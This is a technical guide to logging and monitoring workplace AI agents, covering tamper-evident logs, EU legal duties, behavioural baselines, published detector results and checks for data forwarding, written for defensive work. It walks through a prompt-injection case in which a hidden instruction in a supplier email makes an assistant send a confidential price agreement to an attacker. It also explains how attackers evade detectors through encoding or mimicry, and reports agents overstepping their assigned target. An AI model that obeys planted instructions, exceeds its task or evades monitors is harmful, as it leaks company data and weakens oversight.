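Encryption can enforce the limits on access. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with its own key, calculated from its batch's key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't calculate the others. But if a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can decrypt the whole batch.

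Storing the text separately also makes deletion easier. If the chain covers only a hash of the text, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. When personal data sits inside the chained entry, as it can in Sharif's format, the company has to replace the entry with a "tombstone", which records the deletion and its reason. The tombstone has a different hash from the original, so the next link fails. Sharif proposes storing the original hash in the tombstone and having the checking software accept the break. Someone could hide an embarrassing entry the same way, so the company should require a signed approval for each tombstone.

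### When the log carries the attack

A stored copy of message 9 still contains its hidden instruction. If the investigator asks an AI tool to summarise the session, the instruction enters that tool's context and may work again. The risk is greater for a tool that reads every log automatically, because an outsider can reach it by sending the company an email.

Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment with agents that manage computer systems and read those systems' logs. Attackers sent requests that left misleading text in the logs, and the agents then compromised the systems they managed. Cleaning the log data according to its expected structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

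A company should treat the text in a log as untrusted. An AI tool that reads the full text shouldn't be able to send messages or change settings. An AI tool can answer many questions from the event fields, such as times and tool names, without reading the text.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). These events must help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works in use. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, requires otherwise. The Act doesn't prescribe hash chains, and for most systems it doesn't list the fields a log must contain.

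These duties would not normally apply to an assistant that summarises supplier emails. The high-risk categories cover certain regulated products and uses in areas such as credit, education, policing and employment. The employment category includes screening job applicants and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour, so the same assistant could become high-risk if a manager used it to rank applicants. An AI tool that reads assistants' logs to assess employees could also fall into this category.

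These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the law took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Data-protection law already applies, whether or not an assistant is high-risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for logging employees' prompts, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and can't keep personal data longer than necessary. A company that keeps a log to investigate leaks can't automatically use it to judge how hard employees work. It must also complete a written impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to pose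 a high risk to employees. Employees can ask the company to erase their data, but it may keep what it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. Keyed hashes usually remain personal data because the company holds the key that links them to people.

Secret monitoring is especially hard to defend. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

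### The status of the IETF draft

Sharif wrote *Agent Audit Trail* partly to give companies a standard way to meet the AI Act's logging duties. He submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and publication on the IETF's website doesn't mean approval. Its page for the first version, dated 29 March 2026, lists the text as an individual draft that no IETF group has taken on. The second version, dated 19 August, expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Several other drafts cover similar topics, including *AGTP-LOG* and *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), so a vendor that claims to follow "the IETF standard" for agent logs would be wrong for now.

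The August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's duties, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks earlier. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Its most useful addition for an audit requires the recorder in high-risk systems to write one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and another afterwards with the result. If the software crashes halfway through sending an email, the first entry still shows that the agent had permission to try.

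## Building a baseline of normal agent behaviour

A company whose agents run 50,000 sessions a day can't have people read every record, so software has to pick out the few sessions worth reading. One way is to build a baseline, a description of how an agent normally behaves, and compare each new session with it.

### From logged sessions to alerts

The company first decides whose behaviour the baseline will describe.

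| Unit | What counts as unusual | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A step this agent rarely takes for anyone | Mixes the work of every department |
| One user | Requests unlike this employee's usual ones | Few sessions per employee |
| One role | Work unlike that of others in the same job | Jobs overlap and change |
| One kind of task | A step that such requests rarely need | Someone has to sort requests into kinds |

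In the supplier-email example, a baseline for "summarise an email thread" would be the most useful, because that request almost never requires an outgoing message. A baseline for the whole agent would include thousands of sessions in which employees asked it to send something.

The company then collects sessions it believes are harmless. Nobody can read them all, so they may include an undiscovered attack, which would then count as normal in the baseline. The company can reduce this risk by leaving out periods with known incidents and checking a random sample by hand. The collection should cover at least a full month, or routine month-end work will look abnormal.

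Software uses the read and action records to extract features of each session, such as the tools called, their order, the number of files read and the sensitivity labels. OpenTelemetry's default settings would provide little more than tool names and times.

A model turns the features into a score. To set a threshold, the company scores harmless sessions that it did not use to fit the model and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. If 1% exceed it, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags) should stay near 1% as long as behaviour stays the same. Very low rates need a lot of data. With 1,000 held-back sessions, only one exceeds a threshold set for a 0.1% rate, which is too few to place the threshold reliably.

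Analysts review the alerts and mark each as harmless or suspicious, and the company refits the model with the new sessions. If an analyst marks an attack as harmless, similar attacks will look more normal to the refitted model.

Whether the detector scores calls or sessions affects how often it flags harmless sessions. The Aegis gateway has a false-positive rate of 1.2% per call, so a harmless session with ten calls would have an 11% chance of at least one false alert if the errors were independent.

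### Why agents are harder to baseline than people

Employees have habits, such as when they log in and which folders they open, and these usually change slowly and for one person at a time. An agent chooses its steps anew for each request. If it is asked twice for the same delivery date, it may answer after one mailbox search the first time but search, open an attachment and search again the second time, and neither sequence is suspicious.

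*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the security company Rival, measured this kind of variation. Four models used the same harness to judge the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for weaknesses, which produced 10,515 runs. Dar scored the similarity of the mix of steps in pairs of runs from 0 to 1. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58, one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29, and unrelated runs scored 0.23. The warning therefore affected the mix of steps more than the model did, even though every run was the same kind of work. An office assistant handles a much wider range of requests, so many sequences must count as normal in a baseline that pools them all.

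The models still behaved in recognisable ways. After a failed tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adjusted the same call, while DeepSeek R1 usually switched to another tool. When a provider replaces the model behind an assistant, behaviour like this can change for every employee at once. Adding a tool can have a similar effect.

Agents also act with their users' permissions and mostly do what their users asked. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns agents that employees run without approval, argues that what matters is whether a tool is authorised, which depends on identity and policy. In one of its tests, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script with the same pattern of network connections. Only the remote service differed, so a detector that looked at behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. A baseline can likewise show that a session was unusual, but not whether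 anyone had authorised it.

### A surprise score worked through

A simple baseline counts how often each step follows each other step. Suppose the assistant in the supplier-email example has fetched attachments 1,000 times in harmless sessions, with these results:

| Next step after fetching attachments | Times | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the employee | 700 | 0.70 | 0.5 bits |
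| Fetch more attachments | 280 | 0.28 | 1.8 bits |
| Send mail | 20 | 0.02 | 5.6 bits |
| Delete a message | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The surprise of a step is

s = -log₂ P(step | previous step).

A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Adding up the surprise of every step gives a score for the session. With invented probabilities for the other steps, the session that sent the price agreement scores 8.3 bits:

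| Step | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start, then fetch messages | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Fetch messages, then fetch attachments | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| Fetch attachments, then send mail | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| Send mail, then answer | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 8.27 |

If the assistant had answered right after fetching the attachments, the total would have been 3.0 bits.

The total grows with the length of the session. A harmless session in which the assistant fetched attachments ten times in a row would score 19.5 bits, more than twice the attack's score. Dividing by the number of steps helps, since the attack then averages 2.1 bits and the long session 1.6. But an average can hide one strange step among a hundred ordinary ones, so the company should also record the highest surprise of any single step. This maximum is 5.6 bits for the attack and 1.8 for the long session.

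Steps with a count of zero need separate treatment, because a single one would make the whole score infinite. The usual solution is called smoothing, which adds one to every count. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits tables like this to agents' runs to estimate their reliability, uses this method. The formula is

P(j | i) = (c(i,j) + 1) / (c(i) + k),

where c(i,j) is the number of times step j followed step i, c(i) is the number of times anything followed step i, and k is the number of possible next steps. If the assistant has ten tools and can also end with an answer, k is 11. Deleting a message after fetching attachments now has a probability of 1/1,011, or 10.0 bits. Sending mail has a probability of 21/1,011, which is still 5.6 bits.

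Smoothing also makes unseen steps less surprising when there is little data. If the assistant had fetched attachments only 20 times, a next step never seen after a fetch would have a probability of 1/31 and a surprise of only 5.0 bits. That is reasonable, because 20 cases are weak evidence of what is normal.

This baseline uses only the previous step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a test of whether that is enough, which compares it with a table based on the previous two steps:

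ΔAIC = -2(L₂ - L₁) + 2(n₂ - n₁).

L₁ and L₂ are the log-likelihoods of the shorter and longer tables, which measure how well each table fits the data, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of probabilities to estimate in each. A positive result favours the shorter table. With ten tools, the longer table has 1,000 more probabilities to estimate, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 1,000 to be worth using.

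In Dar's data, looking back more than one step barely improved predictions of the next step. With 29 kinds of step, knowing the current one reduced the average uncertainty about the next from 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the one before reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. An earlier step can still matter in rare sessions that have little effect on these averages. If the assistant had checked a calendar between fetching the price agreement and sending it, the score for the send would depend only on the calendar check and ignore the fetch. Rules that connect a read to a later send cover this case better. Such a baseline can also be noisy, because the average step still carries 3.3 bits of uncertainty and a step of 5.6 bits would be only 2.3 bits above that.

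A surprise threshold is easier to judge as a probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, gives the example of a medical assistant that normally answers questions about drug interactions cautiously. The baseline assigns a 4% probability to a confident answer without sources. The surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 3.22, above the example's threshold of 2.5. That threshold flags any kind of answer with a probability below about 8%, so if the baseline is accurate, it would flag 4% of ordinary answers to these questions.

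### Rare steps are often harmless

A surprise score measures how rare a step is, and rare steps can be good. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) analysed 347 tasks by one agent and found that it checked its work immediately after an action only 2.1% of the time. A check would therefore score 5.6 bits, the same as the email that leaked the price agreement. The paper describes the lack of checking as the agent's most significant weakness, so the score would flag a step the agent should take more often.

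Dar found something similar in the runs that were least likely under each model's own table. The agents had looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, and most of these runs ended with the agent correctly concluding that the code wasn't used in production.

Scores that combine several signs of abnormality have also had modest results. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random bad session a higher score than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested how well a score based on unusual endings, repeated loops, session length and other signs could find failed runs in two collections of coding-agent runs. Its AUROC was 0.747 on one and 0.653 on the other. The score might do better or worse at detecting attacks.

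A baseline can also track changes in risk level instead of tool calls. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five levels, from safe to violated, and estimates how often agents move between them from 285 runs with 2,375 steps. An agent at the safe level stayed there 54% of the time and moved to mild risk 32% of the time. 13% of steps from mild risk led straight to a violation. Modelling transitions between five levels takes far less data than modelling them between dozens of tools, and the result relates more directly to harm, but someone first has to decide which actions belong at which level.

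### Learning whole workflows with TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules for whole workflows from harmless sessions. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It calls a tool that lists valid symptom keywords, then one that recommends departments, and then a tool for each department that returns a checklist for the visit.

A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call those two tools in either order. When both orders appear in harmless sessions, TraceAegis places the two tools on the same level and splits the session into two units:

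- keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics
- keywords, recommendation, psychiatry

The order of the two departments then no longer matters, which removes some of the harmless variation that makes agents hard to baseline.

A language model then uses the examples to write a rule for each unit, such as "patients with knee or arm pain can be sent to orthopaedics". TraceAegis checks whether the units in a new session have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the details satisfy the rule. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist fails this second check, even though its steps are in a normal order.

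Liu and colleagues created 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal sessions had unfamiliar sequences of calls, and the rest had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The F1 scores below combine the share of alerts that were correct with the share of abnormal sessions found. The last column is calculated from the published scores, which imply about 300 harmless test sessions for each agent.

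| Agent and language model | F1, model alone | F1, with TraceAegis | Abnormal sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 97.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.842 | 0.932 | 93.3% | 7.0% |

Splitting sessions into units was the most important part of the design. Without it, the F1 score for the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Detection also depended on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis found only 64 of the 150 purchasing sessions that had familiar sequences but wrong content.

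The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the evidence. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of steps (94.3%). Liu and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for this test, so the result doesn't show how many harmless sessions the company's analysts would have had to review.

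These results probably apply best to agents that follow a fixed procedure, as all three of these did. An employee can ask an office assistant for almost anything, so many harmless sessions would contain a sequence that was not in TraceAegis's examples. TraceAegis also never removes a relationship between tools once it has found one, so if an attacked session gets into the harmless examples, its sequence stays acceptable until someone removes the session and rebuilds the rules.

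### What metadata and content contribute to detection

A company that keeps content out of its logs needs to know how much detection ability it loses. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that used only metadata with detectors that also used the text of tool calls. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a number derived from a hash of the arguments, and the length of the response. Zavrak represented the text of each call's arguments and response as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

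The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks such as setting alarms and managing files. The attackers had changed the arguments of tool calls, their results, or both. These detectors learned from labelled examples of both kinds of session, unlike a baseline fitted only to harmless ones.

| Features | Detector | AUROC | Attacks found | False-positive rate |
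|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network (GAT) | 0.640 | Not given here | Not given here |
| Content | Graph neural network (GAT) | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Content | Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Content | Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| Content | XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

A graph neural network represents each tool call as a point linked to neighbouring calls and to calls that use its output. Random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, had the highest AUROCs without any information about these links, so most of the useful signal was in the text. A company could therefore start with a fairly simple model, provided its log contains each call's arguments and results.

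The overall scores obscure a weakness that matters for forwarding. In one breakdown, the GraphSAGE detector found 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 36.8% of the 57 that changed arguments alone, as swapping one recipient for another would. The embeddings also covered only the first 512 characters of each text, so they would omit an instruction hidden further down, as would the default export of Claude transcripts.

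### How a random split inflates the score

To test a detector, a researcher trains it on some sessions and holds back the rest. With a random split, sessions from the same task can end up in both groups. The detector can then score well through task memorisation, which means recognising the task rather than the attack. For example, if nearly all the training sessions for an alarm-setting task were attacked, the detector could flag every test session that used the alarm tool and get most of them right.

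Zavrak compared a random split with one that kept all sessions of a task in the same group:

| Features | Random split | Separate tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 |

Metadata alone scored slightly higher on a random split than content did on new tasks. But when metadata was tested on new tasks, almost two-thirds of its apparent advantage over chance disappeared. A company that tests a vendor's detector should therefore hold back entire kinds of task, along with all sessions from the most recent weeks.

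### Harmless and attacked sessions from different models

The harmless sessions in RAS-Eval came from eight language models, but the attacked ones all came from one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could therefore score well by recognising that model's writing style.

The effect could be large. Each model ran each of the 80 tasks at most once in the harmless setting, so at most 80 of the 605 harmless sessions came from GLM-4-Flash. A detector that identified this model perfectly but had no information about attacks would flag every attacked session and at most 13% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC would be at least 0.93, above the 0.917 that GraphSAGE reached with content.

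Zavrak acknowledges this problem and partially checked for it. A classifier given only metadata could not identify which harmless sessions came from GLM-4-Flash (AUROC 0.41). The metadata results are therefore unlikely to have depended on the model, but the check didn't cover text, which the best detectors used. There were too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions to repeat the study with that model alone.

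The high scores for content therefore don't prove that the detectors recognise attacks. In a company where one model produces both harmless and attacked sessions, writing style could not help the detectors tell them apart, and the AUROC could be much lower than 0.975. A detector that relied on style could also raise thousands of false alerts after the company changed models.

Results on ATBench, another dataset in the study, were much weaker. It has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, most of them short. The best AUROC among the simpler classifiers was 0.784, and their false-positive rates ranged from 21% to 31%. Repeating the main experiment requires the older release of RAS-Eval, because *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since rebuilt the benchmark with 200 normal and 800 attack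 tasks.

### Where the 66.7% false-positive rate comes from

Zavrak also cites a false-positive rate of 66.7% from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to classify agent traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. Zavrak's comparison table wrongly lists this detector as XGBoost or random forest.

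Del Rosario tested the model on 30 traces, 15 of them harmless. It called 10 of the harmless traces malicious (66.7%) and the other 5 suspicious, so it cleared none of them. With only 15 harmless traces, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 38% to 88%. In one of the false alarms, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which is ordinary office work.

Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless and showing it examples changed none of the results. The figure is a reason to include enough normal sessions when training a detector, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of detector.

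### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. If 5 of a company's 50,000 daily sessions are attacked, a detector that finds 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1% will produce about 500 false alerts a day and four or five real ones.

True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alerts: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Share of alerts that are true: 4.5 / (4.5 + 500) ≈ 0.9%

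An analyst would have to review about 112 alerts to find one attack. Reviewing a day's alerts at five minutes each would take 42 hours. A false-positive rate of 7.1%, that of Zavrak's XGBoost detector, would produce about 3,550 false alerts a day. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 11,000.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one attacked session with one harmless session, whereas the company has 10,000 harmless sessions for every attacked one. A buyer should ask a vendor how many alerts to expect per day at the company's session volume.

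### Reducing the number of alerts to review

Combining signals can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose a second check, based on different information, flags 90% of attacked sessions and 2% of harmless ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, reviewing only the sessions that both flag leaves about 10 false alerts and 4 true ones. Errors are rarely fully independent, though. Two detectors that both give high scores to long sessions will flag many of the same harmless ones. Requiring both to agree also misses some attacks.

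The company can also rank alerts by possible damage. A session with a 2% chance of being an attack should come before one with a 10% chance if the assistant sent a confidential contract outside the company in the first and only read a public brochure in the second.

Fixed rules work better than scores for rare, serious actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details or giving an outsider access to a shared folder. If agents take such actions 20 times a day, the company can require a person to approve each one, without estimating how unusual it is. In the supplier-email example, enforcing the company's rule about confidential files would have stopped the email whatever its surprise score.

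Analysts can review alerts with the same cause together. Dar describes a revoked credential that caused nearly identical login failures in many separate runs. Grouping similar steps showed that the failures were a single incident. An analyst should still look at a few members of each large group, because an attack may resemble the harmless sessions grouped with it.

Weak alerts should go to analysts rather than employees. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a notice that an employee has to acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. The paper predicts that a detector that constantly interrupted employees this way would lose their trust within a day.

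### Evidence from agents in use

Rival's report describes five cases that users of its Taxi system found in production. These are a vendor's anecdotes about its own product, without error rates or independent confirmation. In the case closest to a security problem, agents were told to investigate only one target but went beyond it in many runs. Each run looked successful, and the pattern became visible only when Taxi grouped the steps that fell outside the task.

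The other four cases were the revoked credential, a faulty search tool, a missing program, and a fact that the agents looked up again in every run. None of the five was an attack. They support using baselines to find faults that recur across many sessions, which is much easier than finding one attacked session among 10,000.

### Keeping the baseline current

A model update can make an accurate baseline wrong. Suppose an assistant used to check the calendar after reading a message 1% of the time, so that step scored 6.6 bits. After an update, 30% of the company's 50,000 daily sessions include it. If the company set its alert threshold at 6 bits for any single step, this harmless change would trigger 15,000 alerts in a day.

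Adding the new model version's sessions to the old ones doesn't fully solve this. If a step has a rate of 1% in one version and 30% in the other, and each version supplies half the data, the combined baseline gives the step a probability of 15.5%, which is wrong for both. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises dividing runs into groups before combining their counts if tests show that the probabilities change during a run. The same reasoning supports a separate baseline for each model version, so the log has to record the version for every session.

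Before employees get the new version, the company can measure the change by running, say, 500 harmless test requests through both versions and scoring them against the current baseline. If the share flagged rises from 1% with the old version to 12% with the new one, the baseline needs refitting. Until the company has enough sessions from the new version to do that, it has to rely more on its fixed rules, which don't depend on the baseline.

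Attackers can also adapt to a learned detector by making their sessions resemble the ones it accepts. Automatic refitting makes this easier, because undetected attacks become part of the next baseline. The company should keep older baselines and occasionally score new sessions against them. If a step scores 7 bits against the March baseline but 2 against the June one, and no model, tool or business process has changed, someone should review the sessions that made it common.

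## Detecting abnormal forwarding

Forwarding checks flag data that reaches someone who didn't already have it. They are narrower than a baseline, which can flag a session even if no data was sent. Security teams ran forwarding checks on ordinary mailboxes years before assistants could send email.

### Forwarding rules in compromised mailboxes

An intruder who gets into an employee's mailbox can create a rule that forwards every new message to an outside address, then read the mail without logging in again. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains in *Email Collection* (2020) why these rules are hard to get rid of. A rule keeps working after an administrator resets the stolen password, and an intruder can hide it from Outlook and most administration tools. Someone with administrator rights can also create a rule for a whole organisation. The entry cites the hacking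 group LAPSUS$, which sent all of a company's incoming and outgoing mail to an account the group had created.

MITRE advises listing the forwarding rules regularly, watching for new ones, and considering whether to turn off automatic forwarding to outside addresses. Finding a hidden rule may require a tool that reads the mailbox's underlying database.

Elastic's ready-made alert *M365 Exchange Inbox Forwarding Rule Created* flags a new inbox rule if it redirects or blind-copies mail to an address that doesn't end with the employee's own domain. Comparing only the ending is slightly risky because, at a company that uses "example.com", an address at "notexample.com" would not trigger the alert. Comparing everything after the @ sign is safer. An older version, *Microsoft 365 Inbox Forwarding Rule Created*, warns that employees and administrators also create such rules for legitimate reasons.

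After a prompt injection, an assistant with permission to change mailbox settings could create a forwarding rule with one tool call, without anyone stealing a password. The action record would include the call that created the rule but none of the messages forwarded later, because the mail server sends those by itself. Disconnecting the assistant wouldn't stop the forwarding. Regular reviews of forwarding rules work no matter who or what created them.

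Alerts for stolen logins, such as those triggered by a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, work less well for assistants, because an assistant uses access that the employee gave it. However, an assistant that summarises mail does not need to create forwarding rules, so the company can block that function.

### Five routes out

A forwarding rule is one of five common routes, and no single log covers them all.

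| Route | Logs that show it | Logs that don't | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message sent by a tool | Action record; mail server's log | Read record | New recipient; confidential data followed by an outside message |
| Standing forwarding rule | List of mailbox rules; log of settings changes; mail server's log | Action record, after the call that created the rule | Review of rules; alert when one appears |
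| Hidden copy added by the tool | Log of the service that delivers the mail | Action record; the tool's own confirmation | Match between requested and actual recipients |
| Link or image address that carries data | Full text of the answer; web traffic log or record of pages the agent opened | Mail server's log | Inspection of addresses; comparison with the text read |
| Hand-over to another agent | Second agent's action record; change history of whatever it edited | Mail server's log, if the data stays inside a business system | Comparison of who can read the source and the destination |

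### New recipients and confidential files

The simplest check is whether the recipient is new. For each user u and agent a, the company keeps a set K(u,a) of addresses to which the agent has already sent mail for that user. For a recipient r:

new(r) = 1 if r is not in K(u,a), and 0 otherwise.

Almost every recipient would be new during the first weeks, so it helps to fill the set of known recipients from the employee's own sent mail. A new address at a long-standing supplier deserves less attention than one at a domain that nobody at the company has ever written to. An address should join the set only after someone has confirmed that the first message to it was legitimate, because if the software adds it automatically, an attacker's address becomes a known recipient after the first theft. The check also misses an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, since that address is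 already in the set.

A second check is based on the company's rule about confidential files:

```
for each message m that the agent sends outside the company:
    if m has a confidential attachment:
        flag m
    else if confidential text entered the context before m:
        flag m
```

The first condition covers files that the mail tool attaches without the model reading them. The second condition is cautious, so it will flag an agent that reads a confidential contract and then emails someone only a meeting time.

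The second condition can also miss a leak if the assistant reads and sends the information in different sessions. If an assistant saves a summary of a contract to its memory on Monday and emails it on Thursday, the contract itself doesn't appear in Thursday's session. For the check to work, the harness has to copy the contract's sensitivity label to the saved summary.

### Comparing the text read with the text sent

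Software can also measure how much of an outgoing message came from something the model read. It splits both texts into every possible run of, say, five consecutive words. Write G(R) for the set of runs in the text read and G(S) for the set in the text sent. Then

overlap = |G(R) ∩ G(S)| / |G(S)|,

which is the share of the outgoing runs that also appear in the source.

Suppose the price agreement contains the line "the unit price for valve 4471 is 12.40 euros until 31 March".

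| Text sent | Runs of five words | Runs also in the agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As agreed, the unit price for valve 4471 is 12.40 euros until 31 March | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Valve 4471 costs 12.40 euros each through the end of March | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The second message reveals the same price with no overlap. This is a serious weakness for assistants in particular, because language models reword text whenever they summarise it. A partial remedy is to compare distinctive values as well, such as prices, part numbers, account numbers and names. Here, "4471" and "12.40" appear in both versions.

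Encoding also defeats that comparison. In Base64, "12.40" becomes "MTIuNDA=". A detector can decode Base64 before comparing, but an attacker can tell the model to use any substitution, such as a different letter for each digit, and no detector can try them all. The detector can still flag long strings that aren't readable text, although harmless web addresses often contain those too.

The percentage is also misleading for long messages. If the agent copied only the line about the valve into a 600-word email, the overlap would be 8 of 596 runs, or 1.3%. The software should therefore report the number of matching runs alongside the percentage.

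High overlap is often harmless. For example, a reply to a supplier may quote the supplier's whole message, but this tells the supplier nothing new. The comparison should leave out any text that the recipient wrote or had already received.

### Volume and timing

An agent that copies an entire mailbox to an outsider will send far more than usual. One way to measure this is

z = (x - m) / d,

where x is today's number of outside messages, m is the median for earlier days, and d is the median distance of those days from m. If an agent usually sends 6 outside messages a day for an employee and d is 2, a day with 40 messages scores 17. A day with 7 scores only 0.5, so this check would miss the theft of a single contract. An attacker who takes a few files a day could also stay below any sensible threshold. Measuring the amount of data as well as the number of messages helps with large attachments.

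Speed is a weaker clue for an assistant than for a person. In the supplier-email example, the assistant began sending the price agreement 24 seconds after it finished fetching the file. An employee who did that would seem to be in a hurry, but agents work at this pace all the time. A message sent at 3 a.m. is a better clue, unless the employee scheduled work for that night.

### Matching tool calls to the mail server's log

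The recipient checks so far use the address in the tool call. But the tool may do something different from what the model requested, such as adding recipients. To detect this, the company needs a record that the tool can't write, and the mail server keeps one.

Mail servers deliver a message to a list of addresses called the envelope, which is separate from the "To" line that readers see. A blind-copied recipient is in the envelope but not in the "To" line. Any address that is in the envelope but not in the tool call that sent the message is a recipient the model did not specify.

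```
for each message m sent with the assistant's token:
    find the tool call c with the same message identifier
    if there is no such call:
        flag m as unrecorded
    else if m went to an address that is not in c:
        flag m as having an extra recipient

for each successful sending call c:
    if the mail server has no matching message:
        flag c as missing from the server
```

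The search covers only messages sent with the assistant's token, because otherwise every email the employee typed herself would count as unrecorded. Messages forwarded by a mailbox rule don't carry that token, so they need the separate review of rules. If a sending call has no matching message, delivery may have failed, or the tool may have sent the email through another service.

Some mismatches are harmless. A mailing list expands into its members, and many companies add an archive address to every outgoing message. The software needs a list of these exceptions in advance. It should also wait an hour or so before reporting a missing message, because deliveries can be slow. By then any unwanted copy will already have gone out, but the company can prevent the next one.

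### The supplier email and a false alarm

In another invented case, set two weeks later, the same employee asks her assistant to send a confidential drawing to a new supplier for a quotation. She types the supplier's address into her request. The last column of the table covers a third case, a routine order confirmation for a known customer, sent with a tool that adds a hidden copy.

| Check | Price agreement sent to an attacker | Drawing sent to a new supplier | Order confirmation with a hidden copy |
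|---|---|---|---|
| New recipient in the tool call | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Confidential data, then an outside message | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Overlap | Flag, identical file | Flag, identical file | No flag |
| Volume and timing | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Match with the mail server | No flag | No flag | Flag |

The attack and the legitimate request produce the same flags. Raising a threshold wouldn't separate them, since both involve one confidential file and one new address.

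The two cases differ in where the address came from and what the employee asked for. She typed the new supplier's address herself and asked the assistant to send the drawing, whereas the attacker's address appeared only in message 9, and she had asked for a summary. A program can search the record of what the assistant read for the first appearance of an address and prioritize alerts where it came from an outsider's text.

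That won't settle every case, because she might have written "send the drawing to the address in their email", and then the legitimate address would also come from an outsider's text. The best remaining option is to hold the message and ask her to confirm it, showing the address and the file name. If her department sends confidential drawings to 30 new suppliers a month, there will be 30 such questions. Nearly all will concern harmless messages, as with any alert for a rare attack, but each takes a few seconds to answer.

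### postmark-mcp

The hidden copy is based on a real case involving Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses' software. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, so that assistants could send mail through Postmark. Postmark said that the package was impersonating it, that it had no part in the package, and that its own service was unaffected.

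Starting with version 1.0.16, the package blind-copied messages to an address its publisher controlled. Koi Security discovered this when its software flagged the change between versions. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public malware database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

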